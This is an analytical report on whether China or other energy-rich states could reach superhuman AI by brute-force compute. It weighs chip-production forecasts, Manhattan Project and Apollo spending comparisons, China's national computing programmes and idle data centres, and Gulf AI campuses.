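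Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei plans for its 970 chip, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, yet SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more silicon in each package, so a single fault would waste more silicon. Huawei also intends to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding, but its AI chips will not use this until 2030. Nvidia is likely to do the same in 2028 with much denser dies.

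Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers process two million wafers a month, compared with some estimates of 1.4 million. They would devote 30 per cent of those wafers to high-bandwidth memory, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

SMIC could probably supply the logic dies for 15 million H100-equivalents. Each takes two Ascend 950s, or four dies, so the total is 60 million dies. At Goldman's forecast yield of 50 per cent, that is about 840,000 wafers a year, or 70,000 a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of 80,000 wafers a month by 2027. If the yield stayed at 23 per cent, SMIC would need about 150,000 a month, which is still within Beijing's reported ambitions.

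China could accumulate 27 million H100-equivalents by about 2031 if the memory expansion succeeds, yields double, packaging keeps up and one project can claim nearly every chip Huawei makes. It would have the electricity to run them. But at its projected 2028 rate, Nvidia would make as many in three or four months. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters EUV and American builders run into worse power shortages. None of the detailed chip forecasts extends far past 2030, so they don't rule this out, but they give little support to an earlier date.

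## Do the Manhattan Project and similar comparisons hold?

The target of 27 million H100s comes from an estimate of what the United States could assemble if it spent on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. In both projects, the United States knew what it was building and could get the parts, so they only partly support the usual argument that a determined state can force a breakthrough by building on a scale nobody else can manage. Private American companies now spend a larger share of GDP on AI than the government spent on either project.

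### The bomb, the Moon and a commission

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the equipment. This is the Pentagon's highest priority rating, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. So despite the name, the commission mostly wanted the government to pay private firms and give their orders priority. It did not say how much the programme should cost.

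The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about 15 times the first estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year it took 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years and also peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 per cent for the Apollo era covers all of NASA's spending, which was nearer 0.6 per cent by the research service's budget figures.

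The bomb project is the best historical example of a state turning electricity into a weapon. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, machines called calutrons used huge electromagnets to separate the rare kind of uranium that explodes from the common kind. Reed compared the site's records with national statistics in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that in August 1945, its busiest month, it averaged 269 MW, or 0.9 per cent of the country's generation. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, later wrote that the complex consumed one-seventh of American electricity, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still repeats this wrong figure. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, because the site's full capacity was about an eighth of the authority's.

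In both China and America, data centres of all kinds now use a larger share of national electricity than Oak Ridge did. If the Berkeley laboratory's forecast for 2030 is right, the American share will come close to the one Nichols imagined.

### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what a US national project could do by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, take over private firms' compute, and spend the same share of GDP as the bomb or space programmes did at their peak. Their first method starts from that spending, and the intermediate results below follow from their stated assumptions.

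| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4% of GDP | $122 billion a year |
| NASA's peak share, 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion a year |
| 80% of the larger budget goes on hardware | $195 billion a year |
| Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, the H100's rate | 4.3 million H100-equivalents in the first year |
| Three years of buying, with 30% more speed per dollar each year | 17 million H100-equivalents |
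| A 100-day run at 40% of peak speed, in 16-bit operations | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The same run in 8-bit operations, twice as fast | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Berg and Ho's second method starts from the chips. They projected Nvidia's sales forward, assumed that the United States would keep its share of the world's AI compute, and allocated nearly all of that share to the project. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their account, about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. To reach that total, the chips would have to run at 64 per cent of peak speed. At the 40 per cent used in the first method, they would produce 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which rounds to Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10^29. That is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025.

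An earlier Epoch AI report had not expected training runs of about this size until around 2030, so Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could bring them forward by roughly two years. Little of that gain comes from extra money, because the $244 billion a year was about what they expected American companies to spend anyway. They estimated that pooling alone would give one project four or five times as much compute as the largest company had. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would save about a year.

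The power estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, a little more than New York City's average demand. They seem to have applied their assumption of 40 per cent utilisation to power as well as speed. This makes little sense for sizing a power supply, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without that step, the estimate is 18.5 GW. Based on Nvidia's own figures, the same computing capacity would need about 22 GW in the 2025 racks and 17 GW in Rubin machines.

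This matters because Berg and Ho argued that electricity would not hold the project back. Developers had planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but not 18.5 GW. The government could still use the Defense Production Act to jump queues for equipment and requisition power, and it could spread the run over several sites. At 18.5 GW the project would use about 4 per cent of American electricity, which looks manageable but no longer easy.

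Berg and Ho also listed reasons why their estimate might be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan could both trigger a national project and cut off its chips. Buying on such a scale would raise prices. Very large runs also need smaller trial runs first, and these take time whatever the budget. They suggested this was partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### The same budget without Nvidia

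The estimate assumes throughout that money can buy Nvidia chips, which is not the case in China. A Chinese project on NASA's scale, at 0.8 per cent of a roughly $20 trillion economy, would have $160 billion a year, including about $128 billion for hardware. If all 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 sold for $37,300, the recent price of its best one, they would cost $56 billion. The project could therefore buy Huawei's entire output and have more than half of its hardware budget left. Other Chinese chipmakers could absorb some of the remainder, and the rest would push up prices or pay for memory and chip factories that take years to reach full production.

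China could instead pool the chips it already has, which amounted to about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. By Berg and Ho's method, these would perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, one-fourteenth of the American figure. This is an overestimate, because many of the chips are Ascends that gain nothing from 8-bit numbers. The pool would still have been enough for a run about 35 times the size of Grok 3's, so a Chinese national project could have produced a very large model by the standards of 2025.

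Two million H100-equivalents need only about 4 GW, a small fraction of one year's growth in peak load on China's grid. The power surplus would matter only if the supply of chips grew more than tenfold.

### Companies already spend more

Private companies now spend on a scale once thought possible only for a state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that America's largest technology companies would spend $670 billion on computing that year, about 2 per cent of GDP. By the end of October, four companies alone expected to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 86 per cent of what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year.

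These totals overstate what goes into AI inside the United States, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses national statistics to count only investment on American soil, and puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That share is still twice the Manhattan Project's peak and equal to Epoch AI's figure for NASA. AI spending has grown fast since that quarter.

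The chips have arrived early too. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 72 per cent of them go to the United States, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2022, the country will have about 29 million by the end of the year, including those it already had. Berg and Ho expected their national project to have 27 million by the end of 2027. American companies would therefore have roughly the project's hardware a year early without a national project, though not under one owner.

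China spends much less than the United States. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expected the United States to account for more than 80 per cent of some $800 billion of global spending on AI and data centres in 2026. Figures in Roeloffs's *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP* put China's data centre spending at about 0.4 per cent of its GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak, which comes to about $80 billion. To match $640 billion of American spending, China would have to spend 3.2 per cent of its GDP. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* calls the boom "an almost uniquely American phenomenon" and notes that Chinese investment in software and information technology had risen only 20 per cent in a year, from a much lower base.

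Private money may not last as long as a state's. Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, a combined $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. It also reports that analysts expect the cloud companies to spend about 3 per cent of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. If those analysts are wrong and private money runs out, a government willing to lose money for a decade would have an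 advantage it does not have now.

### Chips as the new uranium

Supporters of export controls often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. A country cannot build a bomb without the right kind of uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, so governments can slow the spread of bombs by controlling the equipment those plants use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are even easier to control. Each good covered by the main nuclear export agreement has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

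The Manhattan Project comparison weakens the brute-force argument. Oak Ridge needed a great deal of electricity, but that power was useless without calutrons to enrich the uranium. A country with spare electricity but few chips is like a wartime state with a hydroelectric dam but no enrichment plant.

Controls on chips, however, are easier to get around than controls on uranium. Uranium enriched to the few per cent that ordinary power stations use will not explode, no matter how much of it a country has. But slow chips still work, and a country can use more of them, though this takes more power and leads to more breakdowns. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and a thief can copy a finished model. Belfield also concedes that the whole approach depends on compute continuing to drive progress. If better methods greatly reduced the compute required, controlling chips would achieve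 much less.

Uranium also differs from compute in a way that helps explain why brute force worked in the 1940s. A bomb needs a fixed amount of material, measured in kilograms, so an inefficient process only takes longer to produce enough. The main calutron plant used about 100 times as much energy as its uranium released over Hiroshima, but this hardly mattered. The army also built plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State because it was unsure which fuel it could produce in quantity, and it used both. If superhuman AI needed a fixed and known amount of compute, a country could accumulate it slowly in the same way.

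### Wartime factories and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's phrase "industrial mobilisation" recalls the Second World War, when American and Soviet factories outproduced Germany's and larger numbers of tanks often beat better ones. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts wartime spending at $1,152 billion in the peak year, in 2025 dollars, when the economy was a fraction of its present size. The four cloud companies' 2026 budgets total more than 60 per cent of that sum but are a far smaller share of the economy than wartime spending was.

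War production resembles AI more closely than the Manhattan Project does in one respect. Armies used up tanks and shells, so monthly factory output mattered, and AI chips also need replacing after about four years. But wartime governments could order car factories to build tanks and aircraft engines. Governments today cannot convert factories to make advanced chips in the same way, because these chips depend on lithography machines and memory that only a few firms can make. China can quickly expand power stations, transformers and buildings, but it already has these parts of a data centre in abundance.

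By monthly chip output, the arsenal is on the American side. Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Most of Nvidia's output comes from factories in Taiwan, so a war there could change that ratio overnight. But the chips already in American data centres would remain, and China would start from a much smaller stock.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, and attackers would normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge it. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and stealth.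 The coalition had also controlled the air and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks beforehand.

Aschenbrenner equates the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years with a lead of one to three years in AI, which he thinks would be decisive. He supposes that superhuman AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's, but a lead of one year would be worth only ten. The comparison depends on that rate, for which he has no direct evidence.

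The Gulf War comparison is in tension with his other argument, that China could win by outbuilding the United States with worse chips, because Iraq had the advantage in numbers and lost. Both can hold if enough worse chips can produce a better AI, since the country with more hardware would then have the better weapon. Chips can be combined this way, though imperfectly, while 3,000 old tanks cannot be combined into a new one. Military history cannot show whether chips combine well enough.

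### Pooling a country's chips

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, includes another version of the national project. In its supplement on chips, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), China never outbuilds the United States, and its share of the world's AI compute stays at about 12 or 13 per cent. But China pools its compute in a single national effort and increases the portion used to develop AGI from 20 or 40 per cent (Dean gives both figures) to 90 per cent.

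Dean forecasts that the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. A pooled Chinese effort would have about 12 per cent of them, or 12 million, and the leading American company would have 15 to 20 million. Google's AGI work would have 16 per cent and xAI 12 per cent. Pooling would therefore raise China from a minor player to the level of one large American company. This would help China catch up only while the American companies stay divided, and Berg and Ho's estimate shows how much those companies would also gain by pooling.

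Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well so far. It put the total at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million. The forecast for China looks too high. If all Chinese chipmakers together make about two million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia's sales there continue at the pace of the first half, China would have at most about 5.5 million at the end of that year. To reach 12 million by the end of 2027, it would have to add more compute in that year than in all previous years combined.

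Pooling China's chips would also be difficult. The stock mixes Nvidia chips with several Chinese designs that need different software, and it is spread across sites around the country. Dozens of companies use the chips to serve customers, and a national project would have to take them away from those companies. Pooled chips could still run separate copies of a model well, which would suit AI 2027's scenario of many AIs doing research at once, but they would be less suited to one huge training run.

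Electricity plays almost no part in the scenario. Dean expected AI to need 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, about 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity, and treated this as achievable.

### Is a national project inevitable, or efficient?

Aschenbrenner predicted that governments would take over AI development much as the army took over atomic research. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepted most of his premises but not that conclusion. Electricity, steel, computing and jet engines became essential to modern armies, but governments did not nationalise those industries in the way Aschenbrenner describes. They bought the ordinary inputs on the open market and kept the last few steps secret. Tabarrok sees nuclear weapons as an exception because governments directly control so much of the supply chain. If AI is more like electricity,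 which thousands of users combine with their own tools and data, an army can protect its applications without owning the laboratories.

This is a good argument about what governments need to do, but a weaker one about what they would do if they became alarmed. Unlike electricity, AI has a single stage, training the largest models, that costs hundreds of billions of dollars and that only a handful of companies can carry out. A government could also gain much of the control it wanted without nationalising those companies, by placing officials inside them and threatening penalties.

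Some critics accept a large public programme but dispute the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call it too narrow a template and prefer Apollo because it drew in the whole of society. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. That objection is serious for AI because so much of its progress comes from new methods. Several competing laboratories will try more ideas than one project with a single plan, unless the project deliberately funds rival approaches, as the army did with uranium and plutonium.

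The Congressional Research Service's third case, federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, may be the most useful. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) over 35 years to develop new sources of energy. That is more than Apollo cost, but most people regard the results as less successful. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation supported large plants that private industry considered too risky, but oil prices fell, and the government closed it in 1986. The research service says the bomb and Moon projects succeeded more because they each had one clear goal and the government as the only customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to sell its results to private buyers. AI is closer to energy research in both respects.

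### Where the comparisons break

Physicists in 1942 had good reason to think that a bomb was possible and knew roughly what it needed, and a single test in July 1945 settled whether they had succeeded. Nobody knows how much compute superhuman AI needs, and Berg and Ho's 2 × 10^29 FLOP is only the amount the money would buy. A state could spend the whole sum and find that it needed ten times as much compute, or that a rival had succeeded with a better method and a tenth of the compute. The Manhattan Project overran its first budget 15-fold even though its target was known.

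Secrecy was also easier for the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote that the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and congressional leaders gave it close to a blank cheque in 1944 without knowing what it was for. Secrecy also led to mistakes, such as the United States racing against a bomb programme that Germany had decided in 1942 not to pursue at full scale. An AI programme relies on what Belfield calls "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and listed companies report their spending every quarter. A rival can therefore estimate a country's compute fairly well, though it cannot see the country's methods, which may matter as much.

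The older projects also ended. Spending on the bomb and on Apollo rose and fell quickly, but the results, a working weapon and a safe return from the Moon, remained. Compute loses its value much faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its September estimate was every ten months. At those rates, if a state built the biggest site in the world and then stopped, the record two years later would be between five and eleven times that site's capacity.

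## Is any energy-rich government attempting it?

No government with abundant energy is openly trying to reach superhuman AI by brute force, and there is little evidence of a hidden attempt. China has the electricity and a state that can direct investment, but in 2026 its leaders put more effort into filling half-used computing centres and spreading AI through industry. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have energy and money, but they build with American chips on terms that Washington sets.

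A government trying brute force would buy every adequate chip available, give most of them to one developer, and keep building even if customers did not come. China could afford this, since a budget the size of NASA's would more than cover Huawei's entire chip output for 2026.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

China's main computing programme, Eastern Data, Western Compute, began in February 2022. Companies in the crowded eastern provinces send their data to centres in the west, where land and power are cheap. The programme has eight national hubs and ten clusters, according to an article from the Communist Party journal Qiushi, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Inner Mongolia had about one-seventh of the country's computing power by May 2026. Data centres there paid about 0.33 yuan (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than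 half the price around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

Surplus electricity is part of China's motive for building data centres. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the country's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a source of demand for power, and that planners want to connect data centres directly to wind and solar farms. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions where grid operators most often curtail renewable power. If Ma is right, China is partly using computing to solve an electricity problem, which is the reverse of using electricity to reach superhuman AI. Using up surplus power gives planners little reason to prefer training leading models over other computing,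 such as processing payments.

### Why so many centres sat idle

The programme set off a building boom among local governments. Reuters (2025) found in procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. By mid-2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 centres, and four Reuters sources put the centres' utilisation at around 20 to 30 per cent. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites a similar estimate from Chinese news outlets that up to 80 per cent of new computing resources were unused.

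Distance was one cause. Planners wanted data to reach users within 20 milliseconds by 2025, and many western centres missed that target. The delay hardly matters for training, but it matters for services that must respond instantly, such as high-frequency trading.

Many centres also had the wrong chips. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a commentary in Study Times, a newspaper of the party's training school for officials, which said that some local state-backed companies had bought mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models. The article also cites SemiAnalysis as saying that older buildings often cannot house AI servers without costly refitting. Yanggao, a county in Shanxi that advertises itself as a computing centre, has a giant site with wind, solar and coal power, a cold climate and a river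 for cooling. A manager there told The Economist, in an article carried by Mint, that less than 0.1 per cent of its chips could do the heavy calculation that training needs.

Local incentives made both problems worse. Investors and officials expected government bodies and state firms to become customers, so they built data centres without checking demand. The centres mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are hard to run together as one system.

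Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was short of compute at the same time. Its capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, below its target, and its president blamed long periods when it could not buy the GPUs it wanted (China Securities Journal, 2026). Tencent would have had good reason to rent the idle centres if their chips had suited large models, so the centres are a poor reserve for a national AI project.

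Data-centre use seems to have improved since, though the newer figures measure different things. Study Times reported rack occupancy of 71.4 per cent nationwide in June 2026, but a full rack can hold chips that do little work. An executive of Sugon, a supercomputer maker that sells shared scheduling systems, told a newspaper in Guiyang that such scheduling had raised use across one network from under 50 per cent to full load.

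Beijing responded by restricting construction. In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, banned local governments from small computing projects and set out to require that projects have buyers in advance and meet a minimum rate of use. Officials cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. On 16 October 2026 President Xi Jinping, visiting a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, warned against blind competition. Debt helps explain the caution, because local governments still had 6.5 trillion yuan (about $970 billion) of hidden liabilities at the end of 2025. Even the head of SMIC, which makes chips for data centres, warned that rushed data centres could stand idle, according to Tom's Hardware.

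### The national computing pool

Beijing is still planning a large expansion. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang mentioned very large computing clusters for the first time in his annual address. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan for state telecoms companies to run most of a national network of data centres, with at least 80 per cent of the technology from Chinese suppliers. The $295 billion would be spent over five years and is less than half of what American technology companies will spend in 2026 alone. The plan leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, but they spend only an eighth as much as their American counterparts, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cites.

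In July the NDRC cited a broader estimate of 4 trillion yuan, about $600 billion, for new computing networks between 2026 and 2030. That is $120 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of China's GDP, which is between the peak shares of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and NASA. The money would be spread over many owners and uses.

China's industry ministry has a 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOP per second of "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI compute, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. An exaFLOP is 10^18 operations, so if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target equals about 9.8 million H100s. By the same measure, China had the equivalent of 1.59 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That total is a little below the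 two million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies.

Reaching the target would take growth of 44 per cent a year, far slower than the world's AI compute has grown since 2022, so officials may have set a figure they are sure to beat. Still, the target is a little over a third of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thought an American national project could assemble by 2027. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for Horinger, it would need about 21 GW, which China's grid could easily supply.

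Officials also want to join the country's public computing centres into one network by 2028. They describe the effort in their action plan as market-led with government support. At the end of 2025 the national platform monitored 1,129 centres and could assign work to 110,000 petaFLOP per second of computing capacity, about 7 per cent of the national total. That equals roughly 110,000 H100s, in theory enough for a training run the size of Grok 3's if they worked as one cluster.

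China's national computing grid would not normally let anyone train a bigger model. Its scheduling platform sends each job to a centre with room for it, which raises the use of existing chips. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes the goal as computing that customers can use as easily as a light switch.

The Qiushi article comes closest to an official case for brute force. Its author, the network scientist Liu Yunjie, argues that the foreign blockade prevents China from copying the West's chip-led approach, and that it should instead link its scattered computing centres into one immense supercomputer, "winning through strength in numbers". Liu says Chinese tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. This is plausible if each site held a full copy of the model and exchanged only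 its updates. But Liu's laboratory develops advanced networks, so he may have an interest in promoting this approach, and even a perfect network would not give China more chips.

### Sugon 8000 and LineShine

China's largest showpiece for AI is the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips in Zhengzhou. Sugon finished it on 10 July 2026 and connected it to the National Supercomputing Internet, a network that rents out computing time. An earlier stage with 60,000 chips was the country's largest cluster dedicated to scientific uses of AI, such as drug discovery, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). In Global Times' *Small build, massive computing*, the chief designer, Li Bin, said Sugon had built the system to switch between exact scientific calculation and the less exact kind that AI uses. Global Times reported that it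 could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens if used only for inference.

The number of cards is a poor guide to speed. *China's AI compute*, by Sinolytics, warns that Chinese vendors' announcements are not comparable, since some count the chips in a cabinet and others count the chips in a cluster or the chips delivered. If each Sugon card were as fast as one of Huawei's recent chips, the cluster would equal 49,000 to 78,000 H100s. At 30 per cent of peak speed, which Meituan reached, it would perform 1.3 to 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is more than ten times what LongCat-2.0 seems to have needed, but at most half of Grok 3's training compute. So the Sugon 8000 could probably train a model that was good by the standards of early 2025. It has only about 4 to 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI site in the world.

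LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is even less suited to the task. It became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, reaching 2.198 exaFLOP per second on the standard test, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks such machines. It remained first in November. But the test uses 64-bit numbers, which suit climate and physics simulations, and LineShine runs on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and has no AI chips. If those processors handle 16-bit numbers four times as fast as 64-bit ones, a generous assumption, it equals about 11,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of Colossus 2. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) saw it more as evidence of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its place in the AI race.

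### Is there a secret race?

AI 2027 and the American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme both treat AGI as the prize in a race with China. A state could hide an effort to build AGI better than a listed company could. The suspicion that China is making such an effort has some support. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a call to "explore development paths for AGI", and Alibaba announced in October 2025 that it was pursuing AGI. Liu's article presents computing power as a matter of national defence. LineShine entered the supercomputer ranking in first place, which China had not held for years, so Chinese laboratories can evidently finish a very large machine before outsiders list it.

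Most of the public record suggests that China is pursuing other goals. The Economist reported that China's leaders were mainly interested in using AI in vehicles, robots and factories, and had until recently seemed wary of AGI. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the central guidelines calling for a national computing network are about "new quality productive forces", the party's term for advanced industry. Chongqing's city government aims to have more than 10,000 companies using its computing services and 100 combined uses of AI by 2027. It also plans large clusters in Xinjiang as "token factories", which suggests that it intends to sell inference to customers.

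Public documents are weak evidence about a secret programme, because a government would hardly announce one. Chip counts are better evidence. A hidden project that took a tenth of China's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run nearly twice the size of Grok 3's, and other buyers might not have noticed the loss. A project with most of the country's chips would have had to take them from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and dozens of other firms, which were visibly still using theirs. Beijing could therefore be hiding a serious research effort, but probably not one large enough to outbuild the leading American companies.

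Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 is also evidence against a secret race, since a government in a hurry would buy any fast chips it could get, even if only until its own improved.

### The Gulf: energy and money without chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia show what a country can do with energy and capital but no advanced chip industry. The larger project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, and its builders expected the first 200 MW to start in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners.

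A small country's size limits what it can do with its energy wealth. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At its 2026 pace, China could build enough generating capacity for the campus in less than a month.

Saudi Arabia is pursuing AI through Humain, a state-owned company that plans 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In October 2026 it expanded a deal with Nvidia to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At that ratio of 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 3 GW would take nearly a million chips. In 2025 the US government approved 35,000 for Humain, which then expected to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup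 shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia could make a million chips in about two months, so the limit is American permission.

The UAE has better, though temporary, access to advanced chips than Saudi Arabia, which has only a licence that Washington can revoke. A US rule published in July 2026 lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy the chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). To keep buying without a licence after that, they would have to become American companies, and the rule does not specify how. In return for its chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

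Foreign customers will also use much of the compute. Nvidia and Humain have set aside 50 of Humain's 84 MW for an unnamed American client. Nebius, a cloud provider, has provisionally agreed to take half of the first 100 MW at another Saudi site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain needs such tenants to justify its spending, so it cannot keep all the chips for a national model. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf states will gain autonomy over time by joining America's computing network. Joining may well make them rich and influential, but the American government would still decide how many chips they received.

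The war that began in February 2026 also showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video marking the supposed location of Stargate UAE. According to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials are now considering spreading the rest of the campus over several sites, adding air defences and putting some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its damaged UAE zones. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference.

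Investors have stayed despite the war. The Middle East had about 1 GW of data centres in late 2026, with 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned, according to figures in EnterpriseAM. The war has pushed the Gulf further towards renting out inference, because splitting a campus into smaller sites has little effect on inference but makes the largest training runs harder.

The United States is energy-rich, with the world's second-largest electricity output, and the companies building its AI data centers come closest to brute force. But these are private companies that choose the sites, buy the chips and compete with one another. The federal government mostly influences the build-out through permits, tariffs and export rules.

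### Which actions fit a brute-force plan

China's western power projects, 100,000-card cluster and subsidised domestic chips are consistent with both a brute-force plan and an ordinary industrial policy to use surplus solar power and end dependence on Nvidia. Its refusal of available foreign chips, rules against building ahead of demand and modest target for 2030 are stronger evidence of industrial policy, because each makes sense as part of one and would slow a race to superhuman AI.

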